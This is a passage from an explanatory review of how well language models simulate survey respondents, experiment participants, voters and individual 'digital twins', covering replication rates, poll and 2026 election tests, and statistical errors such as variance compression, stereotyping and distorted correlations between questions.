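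GPT-4 replicated 317 of 417 significant main effects (76.0%), but only 39 of 83 interaction effects (47.0%). A main effect is the influence of one factor on the average answer. An interaction effect exists when the influence of one factor depends on another, for example if a price rise angers regular customers more than new ones. GPT-4 got the direction right for 81% of main effects and 62% of interaction effects, while random guessing would get 50%.

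The latest version of the study covers 156 experiments. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, give the study's replication rates as 73% to 81% for main effects and 46% to 63% for interactions. These rates are similar to the earlier results, except that the best result for interactions is noticeably higher.

#### Significant results where people showed none

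Some effects in the original studies were not significant among human participants. GPT-4 produced significant results for 71.6% of these effects in the first version of the study. Hullman and colleagues note that the figure is 83% in the latest version.

At these rates, a significant effect in a GPT-4 simulation is almost no evidence that people show the effect too. If 50 of 100 hypotheses hold among people, the simulation would give significant results for 38 of those 50 and for 36 of the other 50. This calculation somewhat understates GPT-4's accuracy, because some of the original studies were probably too small to detect effects that do exist. Cui and colleagues mention both possibilities, that the model picks up weak but real effects and that it produces false positives.

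Journals mostly publish significant effects, so replication rates make any method that nearly always finds an effect look more accurate than it is. The 76% rate is also higher than the success rates of many replications with new human participants. If some published findings would fail with new people, a model that reproduces those findings matches the literature rather than human responses, so the higher rate may not be the strength that Cui and colleagues present it as.

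The number of simulated participants adds to the problem. Researchers use significance tests to judge whether a difference is too large to be due to chance, and with enough participants even a tiny difference passes. Simulated participants cost so little that a researcher can make almost any difference in the model's answers significant by running the prompt more often.

#### Effect sizes and kinds of study

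The effects simulated with GPT-4 were on average 1.43 times as large as the original ones, partly because simulated answers vary too little, which enlarges any effect expressed in standard deviations. Only 19% of the simulated confidence intervals, the ranges meant to contain the true value, included the effect found among people. The number of participants a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who relied on effects 1.43 times too large would recruit about half as many people as necessary.

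Studies of ethics, moral judgement, race and ethnicity were less likely to replicate than others. Cui and colleagues suggest this may be because developers train models to avoid answers that might seem offensive, even in hypothetical situations. Main effects replicated in 80% of cases when the team used the original materials and in 69% when they had to adapt them for the model, for instance by describing a picture in words.

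The team argue that GPT-4 had not memorised the studies, because it could not give details when they asked about several of the articles. This is weaker evidence than the comparison by publication date in *Nature*, because a model can have learned a paper's main finding from an abstract or a news story and still be unable to give its details.

Cui and colleagues' results do not contradict the *Nature* study, because a model can rank effects well and still fail to identify which of the small ones are zero. If the true effects of three messages are 0, 2 and 6 points and a model predicts 3, 5 and 12, the correlation is above 0.99. With enough simulated participants, all three predicted effects would be statistically significant, including the one whose true value is zero.

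#### A test of newer models

Some models inflate effects much more than others. Hoq and Weninger simulated an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw only the headlines, and the other also saw an AI system's verdict on each one, such as "Unverified" or "Accurate". For each human rating, they wrote a prompt containing the participant's politics, any other known demographics, the headline and any label shown with it. They gave these prompts to GPT-5.2 and two small open-weight models, Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion).

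The first row of the table shows partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that the presence of labels explains after excluding variation explained by the other factors in the analysis. The second shows how much higher people rated headlines that favoured their own political side than those that favoured the other. The third compares the changes in rating across 63 combinations of headline, political affiliation and label.

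| Measure | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of labels (partial eta squared) | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.168 |
| Preference for own side, in points | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.18 | about 0 |
| Correlation with human changes | – | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

GPT-5.2 came close to the human results on all three measures. The labels affected Llama 3.2 more than 50 times as much as they affected people, and the model showed no political preference, yet its correlation with the human changes was 0.72. The correlation alone would have made it look like a fairly good substitute. This experiment shows that inflation is not inevitable, but one experiment cannot establish that newer or larger models have overcome the inflation that appeared in GPT-4.

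### Opinion polls

A poll measures the level of opinion, so it retains errors that would cancel out in a treatment effect, which is a difference between groups. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports a test by the Pew Research Center, a US survey organisation, of whether AI-generated answers could duplicate the results of high-quality polls. In the test, surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

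Simulated respondents also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers appear nearly universal, according to Smith's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026). This can happen even when a model correctly identifies the most common answer. If 70% of a group support a policy and the model gives every simulated member the group's most common answer, simulated support is 100%.

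Recht asks in argmin which sample is right when a simulated one and a real one disagree, since online survey panels also have faults. Human polls do vary in quality. The Pew Research Center warns that polls anyone can choose to take have produced false results for young adults and for rare behaviours, such as military service. Pew prefers to draw people at random, but polls that did so have also failed badly in some recent elections when pollsters weighted the answers poorly. Errors in the poll therefore account for part of the gap between a simulated sample and a single poll, but they do not explain why the gaps are so much larger for some groups and questions than for others.

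#### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Verasight, a US company, has published a series of tests of simulated survey respondents since 2025. It sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in finding that simulations fall short. The first test compared 1,500 real respondents with 1,500 simulated ones, using five OpenAI models. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, did best, ahead of the newer o3 and GPT-5.

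Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* recounts that the simulations were accurate to within about 4 percentage points on frequently asked questions that divide the parties, such as whether people approve of Donald Trump's performance as president, but predicted poorly on less familiar questions. Verasight then tried to build the strongest simulation it could, and concluded in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that the method recovers the overall pattern of partisan opinion on a narrow set of prominent political questions and fails on almost everything else.

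Familiar questions are easier to predict, likely for two reasons. Pollsters have asked them many times and published the results, so the training text contains something close to the answer. People's answers also depend largely on their party, which a persona prompt usually includes. A model can predict from party alone that a Republican will approve of a Republican president.

Errors about the parties can also cancel out in the overall figure. Suppose half the respondents are Democrats, of whom 8% approve of the president, and half are Republicans, of whom 86% approve. Overall approval is 47%. A model that exaggerates the divide and predicts 2% and 96% would put overall approval at 49%, only 2 points too high, even though it is off by 6 points for Democrats and 10 for Republicans.

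The first test showed the same pattern. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* reports good overall figures, but errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 points for the smallest. The most extreme errors probably come partly from sampling error in the human data. In a subgroup of 50 people, a percentage near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points from sampling alone.

For a new poll question, the model has no published results or settled party positions to draw on, so it has to guess the general level of support. A wrong guess usually shifts its estimates for both parties in the same direction. If it overestimates support for a proposed law by 12 points among both Democrats and Republicans, its overall figure is also 12 points too high. In an experiment on the same law, this error would cancel out when the treatment and control groups are compared. GPT-4 could therefore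 predict unpublished experiments well in the *Nature* study while other models failed on unfamiliar poll questions.

Models also attribute party positions to people who don't hold them. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that simulated opinions were mostly stereotypes of partisan positions on every issue they studied. The simulations performed much worse for less common groups such as Black Republicans, whose party and race predict different answers. This undermines a common argument for silicon samples, that they could stand in for people pollsters struggle to reach.

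The overall figures were unstable too. When Kennedy and colleagues reordered the facts about respondents that they gave a model, without rewording them, its estimates of public opinion sometimes moved by ten points or more. A close match with a poll on one question may therefore be luck.

### Forecasts of the 2026 US elections

Elections are a better check than polls because officials count the votes and a forecast made before election day can't draw on the result. They also suit the method, since most people vote by party. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* tested forecasts that the company had finalized for 14 competitive races five weeks before election day.

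Verasight adjusted a detailed population table to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification, then drew 1,000 profiles from it for each state. It used GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, to estimate the probability that each person would vote for each candidate. As in Argyle and colleagues' original study, the model predicted only the votes, so some of the accuracy of such a forecast comes from the population data.

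Verasight compared language-model predictions with averages of real polls from the same day. It scored both on the predicted margin between the Democratic and Republican candidates, using root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared miss) against preliminary results.

| Measure | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error, in points | 8.3 | 6.4 |
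| Average lean towards Republicans, in points | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Error left after removing the lean, in points | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The third row follows from the first two, since squared error is squared bias plus variance. Nearly half of the simulation's squared error came from its general lean towards Republicans. Without the lean, it would have been only about a point worse than the polls. Adjusting the profiles to the 2024 results may have contributed to the lean by tying the simulated voters to views that the electorate had since changed. Consistent with this, the errors were largest for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, the groups with the weakest ties to a party or a past vote.

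An error of 8.3 points in the margin corresponds to about 4 points in each candidate's share of the vote, because each point that moves from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two. That is close to the error on Trump's approval rating in the first test. The two methods differed by only one in the number of winners they predicted correctly. The polls' advantage is uncertain because there were only 14 races and polling errors in the same year tend to go in the same direction.

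Verasight also compared the simulated voters with group results from the CNN Voter Poll. The simulated differences between groups were mostly in the right direction, with a correlation of 0.79, but they were too small, whereas Pew had found differences that were too large. The method of getting answers from the model might explain this contrast. Verasight used probabilities, which allow each simulated person to be partly on both sides, while taking one answer from each person can push whole groups to one side. This explanation is a guess, because the two tests also asked different questions.

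A second test, on the elections to the House of Representatives, leaned the opposite way. Political Science Now's *Polling Without People* (2026) describes how a team from the universities of Amsterdam and Oxford tried to imitate the way people answer survey questions. They gave simulated voters life stories and memories of important events, and gave some of them news as well. The language model then decided in separate stages whether to vote and whom to choose. The team turned the answers into national and district estimates with a statistical model that weights groups by their size in the population.

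The simulation put the Democrats 18.7 points ahead nationally, 10 points more than the 8.7-point lead in the polling average. A version that used only demographic facts was less favourable to the Democrats than the polls, so the team regard the shift produced by the extra detail as in the right direction, though too large. Simulated voters who received news favoured the Democrats more than those who did not, though with substantial uncertainty.

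The 10-point gap is between the simulation and the polls, not the final count. If House polls leaned towards Republicans as the Senate polls did, the simulation's true error was smaller, but a lean of about 4 points would explain less than half of the gap. The other simulation favoured Republicans by 5.7 points and this one apparently favoured Democrats by more than that, although the elections were held on the same day. A user could not have corrected either forecast with a standard adjustment for political bias, because the direction of the error depended on how the researchers had built the simulated voters.

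## Predicting what one particular person will say

An election forecast needs only the totals to be right, but a company that wants to know which of its customers will buy a product also needs the individual answers to be right. Researchers build digital twins to predict these individual answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines a twin's task as answering new questions as the real person would.

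### Building and testing a twin

Researchers usually build a person's twin without training the model further. They put everything they know about the person into the prompt, tell the model to answer as that person, and ask it questions whose answers they have withheld. They then compare the twin's answers with the person's own. They also ask the person the same questions again some weeks later, because people who change their answers are harder to predict.

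For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The interviewer followed a script by sociologists that began with the person's life story and moved on to topics such as policing, and added its own follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words, and the model received a participant's whole transcript with every question. The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

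*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used fixed questions instead. In early 2025, 2,058 Americans were paid $37 to complete four online sessions lasting about two and a half hours in total. The first three contained 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and attitudes to money, along with classic experiments on judgement and a test of whether they would buy 40 products at given prices. The team withheld the answers to the experiments and product choices, 88 questions in all, and gave GPT-4.1-mini the other answers as text to predict them. The fourth session repeated the 88 questions. Accuracy stayed between 68% and 72% when the team tried other models, formats and summaries.

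### What "85%" means

Park and colleagues' best-known result is that the twins matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own. The twins chose the same option as their person on 68.85% of the General Social Survey questions, while the participants repeated their own earlier answers on 81.25%. The 85% is the ratio of these two figures. A twin got about three questions in ten wrong, twice the 15% that a reader might infer from the 85%.

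Toubia and colleagues divided 71.72% by 81.72% and got 88%, but they measured accuracy more leniently than Park did. For questions with a scale, they based accuracy on absolute error, so a twin that answers 4 when the person answered 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 still scores 50%. The 88% therefore doesn't show that their twins were better than Park's.

The division is reasonable, since nobody should expect a twin to be more consistent than its person, but it raises every predictor's score. Random guessing scored 59.17% in Toubia and colleagues' study, which becomes 72% when divided by 81.72%. The twins' 88% should therefore be compared with the 72% that random guessing achieves.

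The score can exceed 100%, as can Maier and colleagues' reliability figure. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times in ten. If asked twice, they will give the same answer both times with 82% probability (0.9² + 0.1²). A predictor that always gave their usual answer would be right 90% of the time, for a score of 110% (0.9 / 0.82).

### Comparison with simple predictors

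The headline figures don't show how accurate predictions would be if they ignored the individual altogether. The current version of Park and colleagues' paper, retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, includes this comparison. It also uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and drops 27 survey questions that were too similar to questions in the interview. The last column of the table shows each accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency.

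| Predictor | Same answer as the person | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Boosted decision trees | 72.6% | 91% |
| Model with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Predicting the most popular answer for everyone has a raw accuracy of 75%. People's consistency with their own answers is about 20 percentage points higher. The model beat the 75% baseline by one point when given demographic facts, by ten when given the interview, and by 13 to 14 when given both the interview and the survey. Boosted decision trees, a conventional statistical method that combines many small sets of if-then rules, did about as well as the best twin. Unlike the model, the trees have to learn from other people's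 answers to the question.

The personality results show that predictions can correlate highly with people's actual traits and still be no more accurate than giving everyone the sample average. Traits predicted from demographic facts alone correlated with the participants' own at 0.73, but the average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as from using the sample average. In the 2024 version, Park's team calculated such correlations across each person's answers, so predicting the averages alone was enough to score well.

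Three of the paper's authors, including Park, have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company was founded, but revised the paper afterwards.

#### A benchmark for demographic prompts

*When Synthetic Users Fail*, from July 2026, makes a similar comparison for models given only demographic facts. It covers 10 questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which asks people in 63 countries about topics such as religion, corruption and immigration. Four models predicted the answers of about 100 respondents per question.

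They were compared with four simple predictors, which were trained on half of the survey's respondents and tested on people from the other half. One always gives the most common answer to the question. A demographic lookup gives the most common answer among people with the same demographic facts, or among a broader group when too few people match. Logistic regression estimates a weight for each fact, and a random forest combines the votes of 300 decision trees.

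On the US questions, the lookup predicted 58.9% of the answers correctly, the random forest 58.3% and logistic regression 62.2%. The best language model tied with the lookup. On the international questions, the lookup was right 38.8% of the time and the best language model 27.7%. All the international scores are low partly because many of the questions have ten-point scales, on which an exact match is hard. Giving partial credit for near misses did not put the language models ahead.

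The comparison favours the simple predictors because they learned from thousands of people's answers to the same question they were predicting, while the language models' prompts included none of those answers. A company with that much data has little reason to use a language model, but for a new question it would have no answers to learn from. The four models were also older than Claude Opus 5.5, but their age is probably not the main problem. When Park and colleagues gave Opus only demographic facts, it beat always guessing the most common answer by just one point.

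### Right about the group, wrong about its members

The same models predicted the distribution of answers much better than they predicted individuals' answers. The table shows results for the two models that always returned a valid answer. The researchers used one kind of prompt to get a single answer and another to get the probability of each option. With the second, they took the most probable option as the guess for the individual. Divergence is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human distribution, where 0 is a perfect match.

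| Model and prompt | US, individuals right | US, divergence | International, individuals right | International, divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single answer | 56.3% | 0.082 | 23.6% | 0.274 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, probabilities | 58.9% | 0.017 | 27.7% | 0.037 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, single answer | 56.9% | 0.072 | 24.9% | 0.293 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, probabilities | 58.2% | 0.016 | 26.7% | 0.046 |

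Asking for probabilities reduced Sonnet's divergence on the international questions by 86%, but it raised the share of correct individual guesses by only four percentage points.

A model that makes the best guess for each person can get the distribution of answers badly wrong, while a model with no information about individuals can match it perfectly. Suppose 60 people out of 100 support a policy, and a model has this figure but no information about who the supporters are. If it assigns "yes" to 60 people at random, the distribution is perfect, and on average it will be right about 36 of the supporters and 16 of the opponents, or 52 people. If it assigns "yes" to everyone, it will be right about 60 people, but the predicted distribution is 100 to 0. With shares p₁, p₂ and so on for the possible answers, random assignment in those proportions is right Σp² of the time on average, and always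 predicting the most common answer is right max(p) of the time, which is never less.

Demographic facts do not necessarily solve this, because errors about different groups can cancel out in the total, as with the two parties' approval of the president. Published survey results in the training text also help a model predict the total much more than they help it predict one person's answer.

### Whether a longer record helps

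Demographic facts describe a person only thinly, so the obvious remedy is to give the model more information about them. Peng and colleagues' mega-study, since retitled *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested this remedy on new questions. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026, and Science News covered it that September in a report by Gupta (2026), *AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research*.

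The team invited the participants from Toubia and colleagues' project back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them took part. The topics included hiring by algorithm, online privacy and the sharing of misinformation. Each participant's twin answered the same questions using that person's full record, about 128,000 characters long. The team then repeated this with only the 14 demographic facts in the record, and again with no personal information.

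| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Individual-level correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 74.8% | 0.197 |
| Demographic facts only | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.001 |

Most of the improvement over random answers came from the model's general knowledge of how people respond. The other 500-odd answers in the record added 0.2 points of accuracy to the demographic facts, a difference that was not statistically significant. (The correlation is above zero even with no personal information because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model responded to the version.)

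The full record improved the correlation by about a third. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen without a gain in accuracy. In their example, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both and is off by one point each time. Given their full records, it predicts 3 and 5, which is still off by one point each time but puts the two people in the right order. On the study's measure of lack of control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but the accuracy only from 89.2% to 90.7%.

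The better ordering is useful to a company that wants to contact its likeliest buyers first. Individual-level correlation also determines how much model predictions can improve the precision of a survey estimate. But the average correlation is low, at 0.197, and changing the model did not help much. The team tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Centaur (the model trained on psychology experiments), and a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on the participants' earlier answers. The best correlation was 0.232, from the original GPT-4.1 with its temperature set to 0.

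#### Why the two twin studies disagree

Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers were closer to the generic model's than to those of the people they simulated. On average, they differed from the generic model's answers by 17.5% of the length of the scale and from the person's by 25.2%. Park and colleagues checked for the same problem and found it only in simulations based on demographic facts, which agreed with the generic model on 75% of questions and with the person on 61%. Simulations with the interview and survey answers in the prompt agreed with the generic model on 64% and with the person on 73%.

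Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than any model Peng and colleagues tried, which may explain some of the difference, but the questions probably explain more. The General Social Survey and the interviews both covered people's circumstances and attitudes. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave grounds for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. By contrast, a personality test reveals little about how a person will react to an unfamiliar experiment on hiring algorithms.

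Park and colleagues' economic games support this explanation, because the model and the participants were the same but the interviews contained little about how people would play. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting the sample average for everyone gave an error of 0.28, so the twins did no better than that even with people's life stories.

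A twin's accuracy on one set of questions is thus a poor guide to its accuracy on another. The paper concludes that an interview about fashion would not be worth conducting for a study of exercise. An evaluator's earlier ratings of similar items would be a better starting point for predicting that evaluator's ratings.

### When a model predicts better than another person

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This seems to contradict the poor record of LLMs at predicting individuals.

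Participants read pairs of invented life stories, each a few paragraphs long, and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. The stories came from 28 templates, in which the researchers randomly varied income, age at death and other details. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs. The researchers collected the model's answers before publishing any human results, so it could not have learned those results from the literature.

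Each choice had two options that people picked about equally often overall, so the correlation between two sets of choices is the share of cases in which they agree minus the share in which they disagree. The correlation between two people who read the same pair was 0.22, which means they agreed 61% of the time. The correlation between the model and a person was 0.33 (about 66% agreement) when the model answered directly and 0.36 (about 68%) when it reasoned first. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later made the same choice 74% of the time.

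A model can match a person's choices more often than another person does, without knowing anything about the individual. Suppose 71% of people choose the first life, about the average majority in the study. A model that always picks the majority's choice is right 71% of the time. Another person picked at random belongs to the minority 29% of the time, so two people agree only 59% of the time (0.71² + 0.29²). People also choose less consistently than the model. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that participants behaved as if choosing at random 30% of the time, compared with 6% to 9% for the model.

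After separating these influences, they estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's true preference in 86% of pairs when it answered directly and 92% when it reasoned first, though the margins of error are wide. This is better evidence of useful knowledge than a match with an old survey. The 31,272 human choices covered 21,270 different pairs, so most pairs had only one or two human answers, and looking up the most common answer would have been useless.

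However, this knowledge was about people in general. The team ran the test again with each participant's age, gender, marital status and number of children in the prompt, and then with the participant's answers to eight questions on subjects such as work, risk and living longer. Neither addition meaningfully improved the results.

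## Systematic errors and their causes

A model that is good at predicting people in general tends to give each simulated person the typical answer for people with the same profile. This tendency causes several of the errors that recur across studies.

### Variance compression

*Variance compression* means model predictions vary less than human answers. For each question, Ahn and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the human answers. The median ratio was 0.63 in Peng and colleagues' mega-study, 0.58 in Toubia and colleagues' survey and 0.49 in a collection of social science experiments.

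The missing part is the variation among people with the same profile, which a typical answer leaves out. Suppose people rate something from 1 to 5, with decimals allowed. Half of them have profile A and an average rating of 3.1, and half have profile B and an average of 3.9. Each profile's average is 0.4 from the overall average of 3.5, so the differences between profiles contribute 0.4² = 0.16 to the variance. If the variance among people with the same profile is 0.84, then

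Var(answers) = 0.16 + 0.84 = 1.00,

and the human standard deviation is 1.0. A model that gives everyone the typical answer for their profile, 3.1 or 3.9, gets both averages exactly right. But its variance is only 0.16, so its standard deviation is 0.4.

Suppose that an experimental treatment raises everyone's rating by 0.2 points and the model predicts this correctly. Researchers usually divide such an effect by the standard deviation of the ratings, which gives 0.2 / 1.0 = 0.2 among people but 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 in the simulation. A study needs about 64 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5, and about 394 per group for an effect of 0.2. A researcher who relied on the simulation would recruit 64 per group and have only about a 20% chance of a significant result.

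Compression also leaves few ratings near the ends of the scale. If ratings follow a bell curve around 3.5, reducing the standard deviation from 1.0 to 0.4 cuts the share above 4.5 from 16% to less than 1%. A company using the compressed ratings to estimate how many people love its product would get a number that is far too low.

Unlike in this example, the real models in Suchecki and Florès's data exaggerated the differences between profiles. This made up for some of the variation missing within profiles, which partly hid the problem. At least with Gemini, the total variance was not far below the human level.

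| Variance, as a share of total human variance | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the profile | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not explained by the profile | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

The simulated answers were also closer than real people's answers to the typical answer for a profile. The correlation with the estimated typical answer was 0.59 for Gemini, 0.55 for GPT-5-mini and 0.44 for real people.

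Training on human ratings probably makes the compression worse, although Suchecki and Florès caution that the evidence does not establish the cause in the models they tested. Argyle and colleagues' predictions from GPT-3, which had no such training, fit this explanation. Ahn and colleagues found that the spread of those predictions was 99% of the human spread, though for only four questions.

#### Answers that nobody chooses

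When respondents can choose several answers from a list, compression can leave some answers with no respondents at all. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, had models simulate groups of 500 people, each described by four demographic facts. The main analysis used several models and three survey questions from the United States and Germany. Of the 128 answer options counted across all runs, 66 were never chosen by any simulated respondent. Five models answered a question about life events, and with two of them no simulated respondent reported visiting an emergency room, whereas 22% of real respondents did. Such a visit is unlikely for most profiles, so a model that always gives the most likely answer leaves it out.

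The problem disappeared when Doudkin asked the models for the probability that each simulated person would choose each option. This reduced the average error by 4.5 to 7.3 percentage points in the eight comparisons where respondents could choose any number of options. On the German question, which allowed at most two answers, two of the three models gave probabilities that added up to more than six answers per person. The totals were worse than before until Doudkin scaled the probabilities down.

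Doudkin estimated population shares more accurately by asking the same models what share of the population would choose each option than by having them simulate people who picked their own answers. The average error was 6.3 points for the direct estimates and 12.4 points for the simulated people. Doudkin works for Minds AI Labs and declares a commercial interest in simulated panels, so this result goes against the company's interest.

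More information about each person also helps. Garzón and colleagues found more varied combinations of answers on all four scales they checked when the profiles included people's earlier survey answers. Further training on human answers, called fine-tuning, can also restore much of the spread.

Widening the predictions by a fixed factor would not fully correct them, because the shape of their distribution is also wrong. Ahn and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.40 between the skew of the human answers and the skew of the predictions across the questions in the mega-study. When they narrowed and shifted the human answers to match the predictions' spread and average, the skew of the adjusted answers had a correlation of 0.75 with the skew of the originals.

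### Exaggerated and flattened groups

If differences between profiles grow while differences within them shrink, simulated members of a social group differ too much from other groups and too little from one another. For example, the Pew Research Center's tests found exaggerated differences between demographic groups. In another example, *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared simulated and real answers to 30 policy questions from a 2021 US survey of more than 17,000 people. With Gemini 3 Flash, the median error in support for a policy was 6.7 percentage points overall, but 20 points among Democrats and 33 among Republicans. The much older GPT-3.5 had a larger overall error, 8.9 points, but smaller errors for Democrats (10 points) and Republicans (29 points).

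One cause is that models rely too much on a few facts in the profile. In Suchecki and Florès's data, personal values, such as how much someone cares about tradition or safety, accounted for about a third of the variation that the profile explained among real respondents. The share was more than half with Gemini and about seven tenths with GPT-5-mini.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, propose two further causes, both in how models are trained. Authors rarely state their own identity. When a text mentions that someone is blind, the writer may well be sighted, so a model asked to answer as a blind person draws partly on what sighted people write about blindness. Wang and colleagues also argue that training rewards a model for producing the most likely text, which favours a group's most common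 view.

The second argument is incomplete because the usual training objective, cross-entropy, gives the best score to a model whose probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. A view that a tenth of the writers express should therefore keep about a tenth of the probability. Later training on human ratings, and the use of only the most likely answer, probably cause more of the flattening.

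To test their account, Wang and colleagues ran studies with 3,200 people, covering 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, while others imitated a member of a group they did not belong to. The researchers then checked which of the two sets of answers was more similar to the models' answers. Four models from 2023 and six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons for each identity on a question about what it is like to belong to the group.

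The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. In one reply about immigration, GPT-4, answering as a person with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. For White people, however, the effect appeared in only 15 of 48 comparisons on questions such as immigration. It was absent when the models judged whether a message was offensive, because the assigned identity hardly changed their answers.

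Wang and colleagues reduced the errors, but did not eliminate them, by replacing labels such as "Black man" with names such as "Darnell Pierre" and by raising the model's temperature to get more varied answers.

Newer models still produce stereotypes, at least in fiction. For *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), 23 recent models wrote about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one fact about the main character, such as religion or income, and the researchers recorded which other characteristics the models added. They asked 247 people in the UK which of the resulting associations reinforced harmful stereotypes. Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. All 23, for example, disproportionately put non-binary characters in the arts and creative industries. Telling the models to avoid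 stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations, but encouraging diverse characters did not. A model may behave differently when it answers a survey question, so these counts cannot be used to estimate survey errors.

### Wrong relations between questions

Simulated answers can match the human totals on every question and still combine in ways that real answers do not. The earlier example shows why. Suppose the same people answer a second question with the same averages and spread, and their answers to the two questions correlate at 0.5. Because both variances are 1, the covariance (the measure of how two sets of answers vary together) is also 0.5. It splits in the same way as the variance:

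Cov(answers) = 0.16 between profiles + 0.34 within profiles = 0.50.

A model that gives only typical answers assigns everyone either 3.1 on both questions or 3.9 on both, so the simulated correlation is 1, which is too high. A researcher could restore the missing spread by drawing each answer at random from the correct distribution for the person's profile. But the draws for the two questions would be independent, so the correlation would fall to only 0.16.

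Both errors occur in practice. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the answers of simulated philosophers correlated too strongly across questions. Suchecki and Florès estimated that the answers to their 15 questions contained 9.7 independent patterns of variation for people, but only 5.0 and 5.3 for the two models.

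Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, found the opposite error with 14 *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The models answered a 68-question Lithuanian workplace survey in the role of 100 of its real respondents. Drawing answers at random from the probabilities brought the distributions for single questions much closer to the human ones. But the correlations between questions matched the human pattern less well for every model, and the match fell by more than half for seven.

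Models that write all their answers in one text can base each answer on the previous ones, and most of the 47 that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested did better. The median correlation between the simulated and human patterns was 0.73. The answers of the same 100 real people scored 0.92, but these people were also among the 263 in the human reference, which favoured them. With only those 100 people as the reference, a second group of 100 real people scored 0.73 and the best models 0.78, so a test of this size cannot distinguish the best models from people. Newer models had no advantage on the audit's overall score. The latest release scored clearly lower than an earlier one in five of ten product lines, and clearly higher in none.

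The clearest errors appear in particular pairs of questions. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations*, tested Jev, a commercial decision model, on yes-or-no style questions from Pew surveys. In a 2017 survey, 63.3% of respondents said that men and women are basically similar in their workplace abilities, close to Jev's estimate of 61.3%. Among men who said that traditional values described them well, however, Jev predicted 16%, while the survey figure was 56%. Among men who said the description did not fit them, Jev predicted 81%, and the survey figure was 78%. Telling the model when the survey took place did not fix the error.

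Wu and Xiao's second example uses a 2019 survey in which 28.0% of respondents had both credit-card debt and a car loan. They gave Jev the share of people who owned investments, had it predict credit-card debt from that, and then had it predict car loans from both. Only 16.1% of the simulated population had both debts, so a bank looking for such people would have missed more than two fifths of them. Accurate totals for each debt would not have been enough to prevent this, because with the true totals the overlap could still have been anywhere from 0 to 40.6%.

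The simulated population also depended on which debt the model predicted first. By the rules of probability, the order should make no difference:

P(card debt) × P(car loan | card debt) = P(car loan) × P(card debt | car loan).

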